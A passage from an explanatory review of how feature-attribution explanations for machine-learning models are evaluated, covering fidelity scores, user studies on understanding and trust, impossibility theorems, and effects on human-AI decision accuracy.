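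On FICO's home-loan credit data, LIME's average error was 0.95 for a model made of smooth curves and 0.19 for one made of small neural networks, while SHAP's errors were 0.003 and 0.001. An error of 0 means that the explanation and the true contributions point in the same direction, and 1 means that they are unrelated. SHAP's errors are low partly by definition, because when a model adds up separate effects, Shapley values recover each effect apart from a constant, which Carmichael and Scheirer corrected for. With the artificial formulas, every method became less accurate as the number of features and interactions grew.

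They also checked whether a simple fidelity score could have identified the better explanations. The contributions in an explanation should add up to roughly the model's output, so the score measures how well a method's totals predict that output. Across the real datasets, the correlation between this score and true accuracy ranged from 0.20 to 1.00. The correlation can be low because a method can get the total right while dividing it wrongly among the features.

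### Why good results may not carry over

A score or explanation method that succeeds on such models may still fail on a real one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a network built by hand does not fully resemble a trained one, and they use theirs only to reject methods. Carmichael and Scheirer note that ordinary neural networks have more numerous and more complicated interactions than the models they tested. Errors grew with the number of interactions, so the results on simple models are probably optimistic.

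The designers of an artificial task also know things that nobody knows about a real one, such as the correct baseline. In AttributionLab, this is the background colour, because the background pixels have no effect on the output. Integrated Gradients passed Zhang and colleagues' test with that baseline but failed with black, which is only slightly darker. A photograph of a street has no colour that means "nothing here", and a loan application has no income value that means "no income information". A method that needs the correct baseline could therefore do very well on artificial tasks and badly on real ones.

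Failures are easier to interpret. If an explanation method gets a simple, fully known model wrong, its developers have to explain why it would do better on a complicated one. But it isn't always obvious which models are harder to explain. On the credit data, LIME was much less accurate on the smooth curves than on the neural networks.

### When explanations of one prediction disagree

Krishna and colleagues found the low agreement between attribution methods mentioned earlier, with a median correlation below 0.5, and named it the disagreement problem. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Each method gives up a different requirement, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

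But some of it is error. In AttributionLab, where the correct attributions are known, a version of SHAP for neural networks found the right pixels but often confused those that raised the output with those that lowered it, even though it is designed to distinguish them. With a real model, a researcher could easily mistake such an error for a legitimate difference in definition.

Fidelity scores often don't settle which explanation a user should believe, because several methods can score well. In *DocXEval*, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and raw attention (a method that reads importance from the model's internal attention weights) were all among the top four methods for fidelity. Yet on one collection of scanned documents, raw attention indicated that the model relied mostly on the page image, while Integrated Gradients indicated that it relied mostly on the text. An engineer deciding whether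 to improve the scans or the text recognition would reach opposite conclusions from two methods with good scores.

People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, producing a misleading attribution while hardly changing the model's prediction.

### What a fidelity score can support

A fidelity score supports a claim about a particular model, perturbation and baseline. For example, a lender might be justified in saying, "On our credit model, when we replace one entry at a time with the average applicant's value, explanation A predicts the change in risk score more accurately than explanation B." A different baseline could reverse the result, so the lender can't conclude that explanation A is more faithful in general. If the researcher retrained the model or trained it further, the claim is about that version, and applying it to the model in use needs a separate argument. Sarpong and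 Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such assumptions alongside attributions.

The claim is most useful when the perturbation is a change that could really happen. If the applicant asks for 36 months instead of 48, the new application is similar to many in the model's training data, so the out-of-distribution problem hardly arises. The applicant might also want to make this change. Scores based on realistic changes like this are harder to design for photographs, where nobody has a practical reason to ask what the model would do if a tenth of the pixels turned grey.

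## Do better scores mean that people understand the model better?

Even if a fidelity score correctly identifies the more accurate explanation, people may not learn more from it. Most researchers who have studied this link compared existing explanation methods to see whether people do better with higher-scoring ones. Baer and colleagues instead controlled how accurate the explanations were.

### A user test from the inventors of infidelity

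The most favourable evidence is a small user test by Yeh and colleagues. They made pictures with a photograph of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one classifier that relied only on the photograph and another only on the caption. Each of 16 participants saw a picture, the classifier's prediction and an explanation, and then said whether the classifier had relied on the photograph or the caption. Everyone did this for both classifiers with each of four explanation methods, giving 32 answers per method.

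| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Correct answers out of 32 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 15 | 47% |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 16 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 17 | 53% |
| Explanation optimised for infidelity | 0.00 | 28 | 88% |

People's accuracy rises as infidelity falls, but this apparent support for the score depends entirely on the fourth method. Someone who guessed would be right half the time, and the first three results are all within one answer of that, so lowering infidelity from 0.55 to 0.35 made no detectable difference to accuracy.

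That method also had an advantage, because Yeh and colleagues computed infidelity by removing the left or right half of the picture and designed the fourth explanation to predict the effect of removing each half. The participants had, in effect, to decide which half mattered. The optimised explanation showed this almost directly, while some of the others highlighted parts of both halves. The test shows that a faithful explanation can help people when the perturbation matches what they want to know, but not that lower infidelity helps them with other questions.

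### Comparing attribution methods on images

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger study in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They collected data from 1,150 people online and analysed the 723 who passed checks on attention and comprehension. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images, and repeated the procedure twice with other images. The test images had no heatmaps, because a heatmap could give the answer away. Participants therefore had to learn something about the model that applied to new cases.

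There were three tasks:

- In the first, the model distinguished huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
- In the second, it distinguished the leaves of two plant families that non-experts would struggle to tell apart.
- In the third, it distinguished red foxes from kit foxes, and half of the predictions shown were wrong.

The model was wrong about half of the huskies and wolves, so participants could not succeed just by recognising the animals. For each task, six groups saw heatmaps from different attribution methods and one group saw no heatmaps. A control group saw heatmaps that marked visually striking areas without using the model.

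Heatmaps helped people predict the model's outputs in two of the three tasks. In the last test on huskies and wolves, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted 84% of the outputs correctly, compared with 63% for people who had seen no heatmaps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. In the leaf task, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients produced smaller gains, and no method helped in the fox task.

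Colin and colleagues compared these results with each method's deletion score. They found that some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful on the first two tasks, and they describe the overall relationship as "weak, if maybe anti-correlated". They do not report correlation coefficients. Insertion and the correlation score from Bhatt and colleagues did not predict usefulness any better.

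The negative relationship is uncertain because each task had only six methods. With that few, a correlation would have to be above about 0.81 or below about -0.81 to be statistically significant. The results are a reason not to use a deletion score to pick the most useful method, but they are weak evidence that greater fidelity makes explanations less useful.

The study also doesn't separate two reasons why a deletion score might fail to predict understanding. Fidelity may not help people, or the score may measure fidelity poorly. Given the problems with deletion scores, poor measurement could account for much of the result.

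In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared fewer methods but used more kinds of evaluation. They recruited 166 graduates in information or communication technology and showed each heatmaps from LIME, Grad-CAM or Guided Backprop. Participants estimated how often an image classifier would be right about a given class and predicted which images it would classify correctly. They also answered questionnaires about trust and satisfaction.

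The three kinds of evaluation gave different results. Grad-CAM most improved people's ability to predict the classifier's performance, Guided Backprop had the best formal scores, and trust and satisfaction did not differ. Some formal scores were associated with people's understanding, but often in a direction that Kares and colleagues found counterintuitive.

Guided Backprop had failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests, so its success on the formal scores is a reason to doubt both those scores and their link to understanding. Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues predicted that people would do best with Guided Backprop, because they thought human perception favours edges over surfaces.

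Neither study can isolate the effect of fidelity. Grad-CAM produces smooth, coarse heatmaps and Guided Backprop produces fine outlines, so people could find one easier to use even if both were equally faithful.

### Scores for counterfactuals and people's ratings

Researchers also use formulas to score counterfactual explanations. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared seven such scores with the opinions of 167 people. They generated 85 counterfactuals for models that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is, or whether a patient has heart disease. Each participant rated 12 of them on questions such as whether the explanation was understandable, plausible and satisfying. The researchers averaged the roughly 24 sets of ratings for each counterfactual into one measure of quality.

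Of the seven scores, only the trust score correlated significantly with this measure across all 85 counterfactuals, and the correlation was modest (0.31). The other six correlations were all weaker than 0.1. The trust score compares the altered record's distance from training examples of its new class with its distance from those of other classes, and does not measure a user's trust.

Averaging over the datasets hid some stronger relationships. In the mushroom dataset, the number and size of the changes correlated negatively with several ratings, with significant coefficients between −0.38 and −0.64. In the obesity dataset, the diversity of the changed features and two other scores correlated positively with several ratings, at 0.37 to 0.52. In the heart disease dataset, no correlation was significant.

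Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity. That conclusion depends on how they coded the answers. On the questionnaire, 1 meant "Definitely Yes" and 4 meant "Definitely No", and they do not mention reversing the scale. If they did not, a negative correlation would mean people preferred larger changes. Either way, the diversity score correlated with the ratings in opposite directions for mushrooms and obesity, so a developer could not use it to predict ratings on a new dataset.

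Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from every possible combination of the seven scores. Even the best type of model was, on average, less accurate than guessing the mean rating. But each dataset had only 25 or 30 counterfactuals, which is little data for learning how seven scores combine. They calculate that, with samples of this size, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more.

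The study provides little evidence about fidelity, because all 85 counterfactuals reversed the model's prediction. Most of the scores measured other properties, such as how many features changed. The score closest to fidelity was completeness, the share of the top five features' total SHAP importance that belonged to features the counterfactual changed. The study also measured people's opinions of the explanations rather than what they learned from them.

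### Controlling how accurate the explanations are

Baer and colleagues avoided these problems by changing the accuracy of the explanations while keeping their appearance the same. They created artificial curves of 200 points that moved up and down at random, and added a peak if the answer was "A" or a valley if it was "B". The peak or valley covered 30 points at a random position. The random movements produced others of similar size, so participants could not easily find the right one without help.

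A heatmap marked the stretch of the curve that supposedly decided the answer. For one group, it covered exactly the right 30 points, apart from some noise that made it look like the output of a real attribution method. For the other three groups, Baer and colleagues shifted it sideways to cover 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch. The heatmap didn't show whether the stretch contained a peak or a valley, so participants had to work out the rule from the curve.

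All 200 participants had at least a bachelor's degree. They first predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves and saw the correct answer after each one. They then predicted its answers for 20 new curves, with heatmaps but no feedback. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Participants | Average accuracy on new curves | Participants who named the right pattern |
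|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. People shown fully correct heatmaps did significantly better than those shown heatmaps with 70% or 55% overlap. This is the clearest evidence that fidelity can improve understanding, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random and the heatmaps differed only in position.

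The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower at 85%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. Baer and colleagues had decided in advance that a fall of 10 points, or two more mistakes in 20 predictions, would matter. The experiment could neither confirm a fall nor rule out one of that size. This matters because developers often compare methods whose scores differ by small amounts.

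Accuracy fell by another 8.1 points between 85% and 70%, a statistically significant drop, and then by only 1.9 points between 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues ruled out this second drop being 10 points or more. They suggest that there is a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference.

A simpler explanation is that accuracy could barely fall any further. At 70% overlap, participants were already within 5 points of guessing, so a further 10-point fall would have made them worse than chance. The first two falls were also similar in size. The results fit a steady decline that levels off at chance, so they are not good evidence that people tolerate errors up to some threshold.

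### Two groups of participants

The averages don't show how unevenly people did with fully correct heatmaps. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many of the others did about as well as guessing. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate heatmaps therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

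Participants who predicted the answers well did not always name the right pattern. Of the 23 successful participants in the group with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the peaks and valleys, 9 named something else and 2 named no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have understood the rule but struggled to describe it. Others may have learned to associate certain shapes with "A" or "B" without understanding the rule. In the group with 85% overlap, 17 people named the right pattern, but only 8 of them predicted at least 16 answers correctly.

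People were often poor judges of their own understanding. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Agreement was still 40% with 70% overlap and 37% with 55% overlap, although hardly anyone in those groups could name the pattern. Ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) in the group with fully correct heatmaps, but mostly negligibly in the other groups. Ratings would therefore give developers the least useful feedback when the explanations were wrong.

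### Limits of the experiment

Baer and colleagues measured fidelity as overlap with a feature they had planted, not with a perturbation-based score, so their 85% can't be converted into an infidelity or deletion score. The "AI" was also a simple rule that never made a mistake, and every heatmap error was a sideways shift. Real attribution methods can make other errors, such as highlighting several unrelated areas at once.

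No group saw the curves without a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether a heatmap with 70% overlap misleads people or merely fails to help them. It also cannot show how much a fully correct heatmap improves on having no explanation, though the curves were designed to be hard to read without one.

The artificial task does remove a problem with photographs. People who recognise a husky may guess the model's answer from the picture even if the heatmap is useless. Participants had no such knowledge of Baer and colleagues' curves, so the effect of fidelity is easier to see. But a loan officer or a doctor would already know a great deal about the cases they were judging.

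### What a heatmap leaves out

A faithful explanation can fail to help people understand the model because of its format. A heatmap shows which parts of an image were important to the model's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. If a heatmap correctly highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model responded to their length, shape or colour.

Colin and colleagues think this is why heatmaps failed on foxes. They took the regions that each method highlighted and calculated how similar those regions looked in the two classes, using a metric designed to match human perception. The more similar the regions looked, the less useful the method tended to be. They suggest that heatmaps may stop being useful once the similarity passes some threshold.

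Their own figures do not fit a single threshold. Integrated Gradients significantly helped people on leaves, even though the regions it highlighted there had a similarity of 0.411, slightly above the highest value for any method on foxes. The general idea is still plausible, because a person can easily tell snow from grass once a heatmap draws attention to the background, but may not notice a subtle difference between two ears.

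Colin and colleagues also tested whether more complex heatmaps were less useful. They estimated complexity from how well a standard image format could compress each heatmap. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but complexity had no clear relationship with usefulness for leaves. The best level of detail may depend on the model. Plain gradients were among the least useful methods for huskies and wolves, where the model used the broad background, but among the most useful for leaves, where it seemed to use fine veins and edges.

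Some people also have trouble with the format of an explanation. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 23 of the 200 participants described the AI's pattern only in terms of the heatmap, such as by saying that it focused on the hot areas. They had apparently not connected the colours with the shape of the curve underneath. Better instructions might have solved that problem, but a more accurate heatmap would not have.

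### What people already know

Whether an explanation helps also depends on what people know about the task. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish three things that a person might understand:

- the task, meaning the correct answer for each input
- the model, meaning the answer the model gives
- the model's errors, meaning the cases in which those two answers differ.

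They reviewed 32 papers that tested explanations on people and found that every quantitative measure of understanding concerned at least one of these. Forward simulation tests how well people understand the model, while asking them whether a prediction is right tests how well they understand the model's errors.

Chen and colleagues use causal diagrams to argue that explanations alone can improve people's understanding only of the model. An attribution method calculates its output from the model, so that output contains no independent information about the correct answer. To spot an error, a person has to combine the explanation with some knowledge of the task, which Chen and colleagues call intuition.

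A heatmap that highlights snow can help anyone predict that the husky model will give the same answer for the next snowy photograph. But a person also has to know that a husky can stand on snow to realise that this answer may be wrong. Someone who knew nothing about either animal could learn to predict the model's answers perfectly without noticing its mistake.

The argument assumes the model's prediction already makes the best use of the information in the model. Under that assumption, the result holds however faithful the explanation is. But if the model's internal activity contained signs of an error that its output did not reflect, an explanation could reveal them. The result also means a fidelity score, which compares the explanation only with the model, cannot show whether a particular group of users knows enough to benefit from the explanation.

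Intuition can also make people misread an explanation. In experiments that controlled what participants knew about the task, Chen and colleagues found that people were more likely to agree with a prediction when its explanation matched their intuitions. People may therefore dismiss a faithful explanation that looks odd, and learn less from it than they could.

### What anyone can infer from an attribution

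Poor formats and missing knowledge are problems with how people use explanations. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attributions lack the information that people want from them, so even a perfect reader could not extract it. Their main theorem is more specific than Sarpong and Commey's description of it. It covers attribution methods with two properties:

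- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's attribution is the same as it would be if that effect were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Suppose two lenders use different risk models. An applicant wants to repay a loan over 48 months, and both models give the application a risk score of 70. Both would give it 50 at the baseline term of 18 months. Suppose also that the other features have separate effects and are already at their baseline values. The attribution for the term is then 70 − 50 = +20 in both models.

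| Loan term | Risk score in model A | Risk score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months (baseline) | 50 | 50 |
| 42 months | 64 | 76 |
| 44 months | 66 | 74 |
| 48 months (the application) | 70 | 70 |

If the applicant asks for 44 months instead, the risk falls by 4 points in model A and rises by 4 points in model B. The applicant can't tell from the attribution of +20 which will happen. The attribution is still perfectly faithful by one test, because it correctly predicts the effect of changing the term to 18 months in both models, but the applicant is asking about a different change.

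The theorem generalises this example. Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases near its current value. Let p be the lowest probability that this person correctly answers "rises", across all the possible models in which the output rises. Let q be the lowest probability of correctly answering "falls", across all those in which it falls. For any complete and linear method, and any way of interpreting the attribution,

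p + q ≤ 1

Someone who tosses a coin has p = q = 0.5, and someone who always answers "rises" has p = 1 and q = 0. Both pairs also add up to 1, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing. The theorem applies to other questions about how a model responds to small changes, such as whether it responds to a feature at all.

The proof works like the loan example. Completeness makes the attribution depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from the input. For any behaviour near the input, Bilodeau and colleagues can adjust the model elsewhere to give the attribution any value they choose. They can therefore build two models that behave in opposite ways near the input but have the same attribution.

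This requires two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the small range the person is asking about. Second, the set of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour under consideration inside that range with a different one outside it. Reasonably large neural networks meet this condition, but linear models do not because their slope is the same everywhere.

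### How often this matters in practice

A worst-case theorem doesn't show that attributions usually mislead people. The models that produce the worst case may be rare, or the user may know enough to rule them out. For example, if an applicant knew that the lender had designed its model so that a longer term could never lower the risk, they could rule out model B. But they would then be inferring the direction of the effect from their knowledge of the design rather than from the attribution.

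Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. For one simple family of curved models with a single feature, they proved that the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They used attributions to judge whether raising a feature slightly would increase the output, and whether small changes to the feature affected the output much.

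SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images. For people who use these methods, this result is more serious than the theorem because the tests used ordinary networks, not ones designed to cause problems.

It also helps explain why LIME did so much better than SHAP on the SimEvals task of predicting the effect of increasing a feature. That task was about the model's behaviour near the input, which LIME describes.

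Plain gradients are reliable for a small enough change, but they don't show how far the slope continues. An applicant can't learn the effect of shortening a loan by a year from either the gradient or the SHAP value.

People draw these unsupported conclusions in important work. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as evidence that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment. But a rule can also have a near-zero value when it has large effects that cancel out. The theorem shows that the Shapley values alone could not establish the study's conclusion, which may still be true.

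### Learning from the model's answers

For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. The applicant could ask for the risk score at 44 months. This method can take many runs if the question involves several features. In one of their examples, checking whether a model responds to any of ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs for a more than 90% chance of detecting a response. The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change.

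People can learn from a model's answers too. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked 280 online workers to predict the behaviour of a model that answers questions about images. Each worker saw 100 images with the same question, such as "Is it raining?" Some workers received feedback on the first 50 images, and the researchers tested everyone on the other 50.

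Workers predicted the model's exact answer 21% of the time without feedback or explanations, and 51% of the time with feedback. Always choosing the model's most common answer to the question would have been right only 31% of the time, so the workers with feedback had learned more than which answers were most common. Feedback also made workers 13 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether the model would be right.

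Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried explaining the model with two kinds of heatmap and a chart of its confidence. None made a significant difference, with or without feedback. The workers were divided among many conditions, so the study could have missed a small benefit. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

Examples are not always enough, however. All of Baer and colleagues' participants saw the AI's answers to 20 curves, but those whose heatmaps had 70% or 55% overlap learned almost nothing from those answers. The visual question-answering model had habits that people could notice without help, such as usually answering "no" when asked if it was raining. But the rule for the curves depended on a hard-to-find detail, and an accurate heatmap helped considerably.

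## Do better scores mean better-placed trust and better human-AI decisions?

A person who understands a model better may not make better decisions with its help. The quality of their decisions depends on how often they accept the model's advice when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong, and an explanation can easily raise both rates.

### How accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors

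Suppose an AI advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right on 80. Without an explanation, its users accept 85% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. The table compares these users with users of two imaginary explanations, one that is persuasive and one that helps people tell right advice from wrong.

| Explanation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
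|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 60% | 8 | 76 |
| Persuasive | 95% | 90% | 2 | 78 |
| Discriminating | 90% | 40% | 12 | 84 |

The last column comes from a simple formula:

accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

Here p is how often the AI is correct, r is how often people accept its advice when it is correct, and w is how often they accept its advice when it is wrong. Without an explanation, people get 68 cases right by accepting correct advice and 8 by rejecting wrong advice.

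The persuasive explanation raises accuracy by two points, even though people catch only 2 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 8. Because the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong, accepting one percentage point more of its correct advice offsets accepting four points more of its wrong advice. If missing an error is twice as bad as rejecting correct advice, the persuasive explanation does more harm than good.

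People who accepted every AI answer would get 80 cases right, so those given the persuasive explanation still do slightly worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, people have to reject more wrong answers than right ones. Users of the discriminating explanation reject 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones.

Researchers calculate a fidelity score from the explanation and the model, without using r or w, so a persuasive explanation and a discriminating one could have the same score.

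The overall rate of reliance also can't establish whether trust is well placed, as the earlier example of the two loan officers showed. Raees and Papangelis found that some researchers report only how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer, and that there is little consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance. They add that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

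### Heatmap scores and team accuracy

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether common scores for heatmaps predict how well people work with an AI. A classifier labelled photographs, and 320 online participants judged whether each label was right. About half saw ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the others saw only dogs, which the classifier labelled by breed.

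Everyone saw the classifier's confidence in its label. Most also saw one of four explanations:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label
- a salient-object heatmap, which marks the most eye-catching object and makes no use of the classifier
- nearest neighbours, the three training photographs with that label that are most similar to the new one in the classifier's internal representation.

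| Shown with the label | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The salient-object heatmap contains no information about the classifier, yet people did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM. On ImageNet, people did significantly better with nearest neighbours than with either heatmap. On dog images, people with nearest neighbours or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than people who saw only the classifier's confidence.

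These figures need careful interpretation because two-thirds of the labels in the test were wrong. Half of the wrong labels were there because the researchers had altered the photographs to fool the classifier. Anyone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on dogs. People with the salient-object heatmap rejected labels more often than the others, which would have helped their scores on this test.

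Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated accuracy on unaltered photographs, weighting each kind by how often it occurs in the full collection. They compared people with an automatic rule that accepts a label if the classifier's confidence is high enough. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, and people who saw only the confidence were right 84.8%. All three heatmap groups beat the rule by about 6 to 8 points, including the group whose heatmap ignored the classifier. On dogs, the rule scored 81.1%, and only people with nearest neighbours beat it, at 82.9%. Most people know what a kettle looks like but cannot tell similar breeds apart, so their own knowledge helped less on dogs.

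The study tested three scores, which were the pointing game, intersection over union, and a localisation score that counts a heatmap as correct if it overlaps the object's box by more than half. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, their correlations with people's accuracy were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. In every other case, the correlation was between −0.12 and 0.07.

All three scores use boxes drawn by people, so they measure plausibility, and their weak correlations do not show that a deletion score or infidelity would also correlate weakly. The researchers used only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the correlations bear only on when people accept right labels, not on when they catch wrong ones. As few as two people judged each pairing of photograph and explanation, and the noise from so few judgements would weaken any real correlation.

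Baer and colleagues also point out that people often judged labels correctly even when the heatmap missed the object, which suggests that they could do the task just by looking at the photograph. A better heatmap is unlikely to help someone who can already see that an animal labeled "bee-eater" is not one.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw nearest neighbours averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. The groups are tiny, but familiarity with heatmaps didn't make them much more useful.

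### Simplified tasks and ratings of trust

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, tested whether evaluating explanations through forward simulation leads to the same conclusions as evaluating them through real decisions. Online participants saw photographs of meals. One group of 183 people predicted whether an AI would say that fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. Another 102 answered that question themselves, 65 with the AI's advice and explanations, 19 with the advice alone and 18 with no help.

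The AI was a simulation that was right 75% of the time. For half of the meals, it explained its answer by showing four plates it had identified as similar. For the rest, the explanation was a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| *Predicting the AI's answer* | | |
| Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
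| *Making the decision* | | |
| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers preferred the explanation that showed similar plates and trusted it more. People who made the decisions preferred and trusted the explanation that listed ingredients, but they caught significantly fewer of the AI's errors with it than with the similar plates. A developer who chose the explanation these decision-makers trusted more would have chosen the one with which they missed more errors.

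Overall accuracy would have hidden this difference. Because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the meals, the formula above gives overall accuracies of about 74% and 73% for the two explanations. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between them.

The evidence against forward simulation is somewhat weaker than the paper's title suggests. Accuracy did not differ between the explanations in the simplified task, and in the real task it differed only when the AI was wrong. The clear reversal was in people's preferences and trust. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

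They think the reason is mental effort. People must study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can decide about a meal by ignoring it and accepting the advice. In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions while talking through their reasoning, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the simplified task. Talking aloud probably made them pay more attention to the explanations, so researchers who use this common technique may overestimate how carefully people read explanations at work.

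Explanations did help in this experiment. People were right 46% of the time without help, 68% with the AI's advice alone and 74% with advice and explanations. But they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI.

Less faithful explanations can even increase trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which a biased model came with either truthful explanations that exposed the bias or misleading ones that did not. Participants were almost ten times as likely to trust the model when the explanations were misleading.

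### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of these studies the AI was much more accurate than the participants. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help and explanations, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the gap between people and the AI is that wide, anything that makes people follow the AI more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they learn anything about the model from it.

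Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 online participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was the words or phrases that supported the answer, picked out by LIME or one of the researchers. For the LSAT, it was a short written argument.

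On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw LIME highlights were right 88% of the time. On this task and the two others, people with the AI's help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

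On beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations of the AI's answer worked like the persuasive explanation in the arithmetic above. They raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, when the AI was wrong, people with LIME highlights were about 5% more accurate than people with confidence scores. Most people could spot the AI's errors on those reviews without help, so they may have learned to be wary of it.

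The confidence score alone was already a good guide to the AI's errors. The AI made eight errors in each set of 50 reviews, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. To be useful, an explanation had to help participants more than simply taking extra care with low-confidence answers would.

Bansal and colleagues tried to combine the two. Their "adaptive" explanation highlighted only the evidence for the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and the evidence on both sides when it was low. People became less likely to agree with uncertain advice, as intended, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. Disagreeing more often with uncertain advice also means rejecting some correct advice.

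For some participants, a researcher rather than LIME chose the highlighted phrases. The researcher's highlights showed what a person found convincing in the review, not what influenced the model. People were about equally accurate with both, so fidelity to the model apparently made little difference to accuracy here. However, on beer reviews, 70% of people with the researcher's highlights said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of people who saw only its confidence.

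### What incorrect explanations do

If fidelity matters for decisions, people should do worse when an explanation is wrong. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 136 people, whom a bird identification test had divided into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each person identified 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI that was right on six of them. As an explanation, some participants read a description of the bird's features, and others saw the three training photographs most similar to it.

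Non-experts were less accurate when the explanation was incorrect. With written descriptions, they were right 49% of the time when the explanation was correct and 43% when it was not. With example photographs, the figures were 49% and 37%. Experts were more accurate with the AI's help than either they or the AI were alone, whether or not the explanations were correct. With written descriptions, for example, they improved from about 48% to 57%, while the AI was right 50% of the time.

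When the explanations were example photographs, correct ones unexpectedly made experts worse at resisting wrong advice. Morrison and colleagues looked at cases in which an expert had first named the right bird and the AI then gave wrong advice. Experts kept their own answer 57% of the time when the explanation was incorrect, but only 29% when it was correct.

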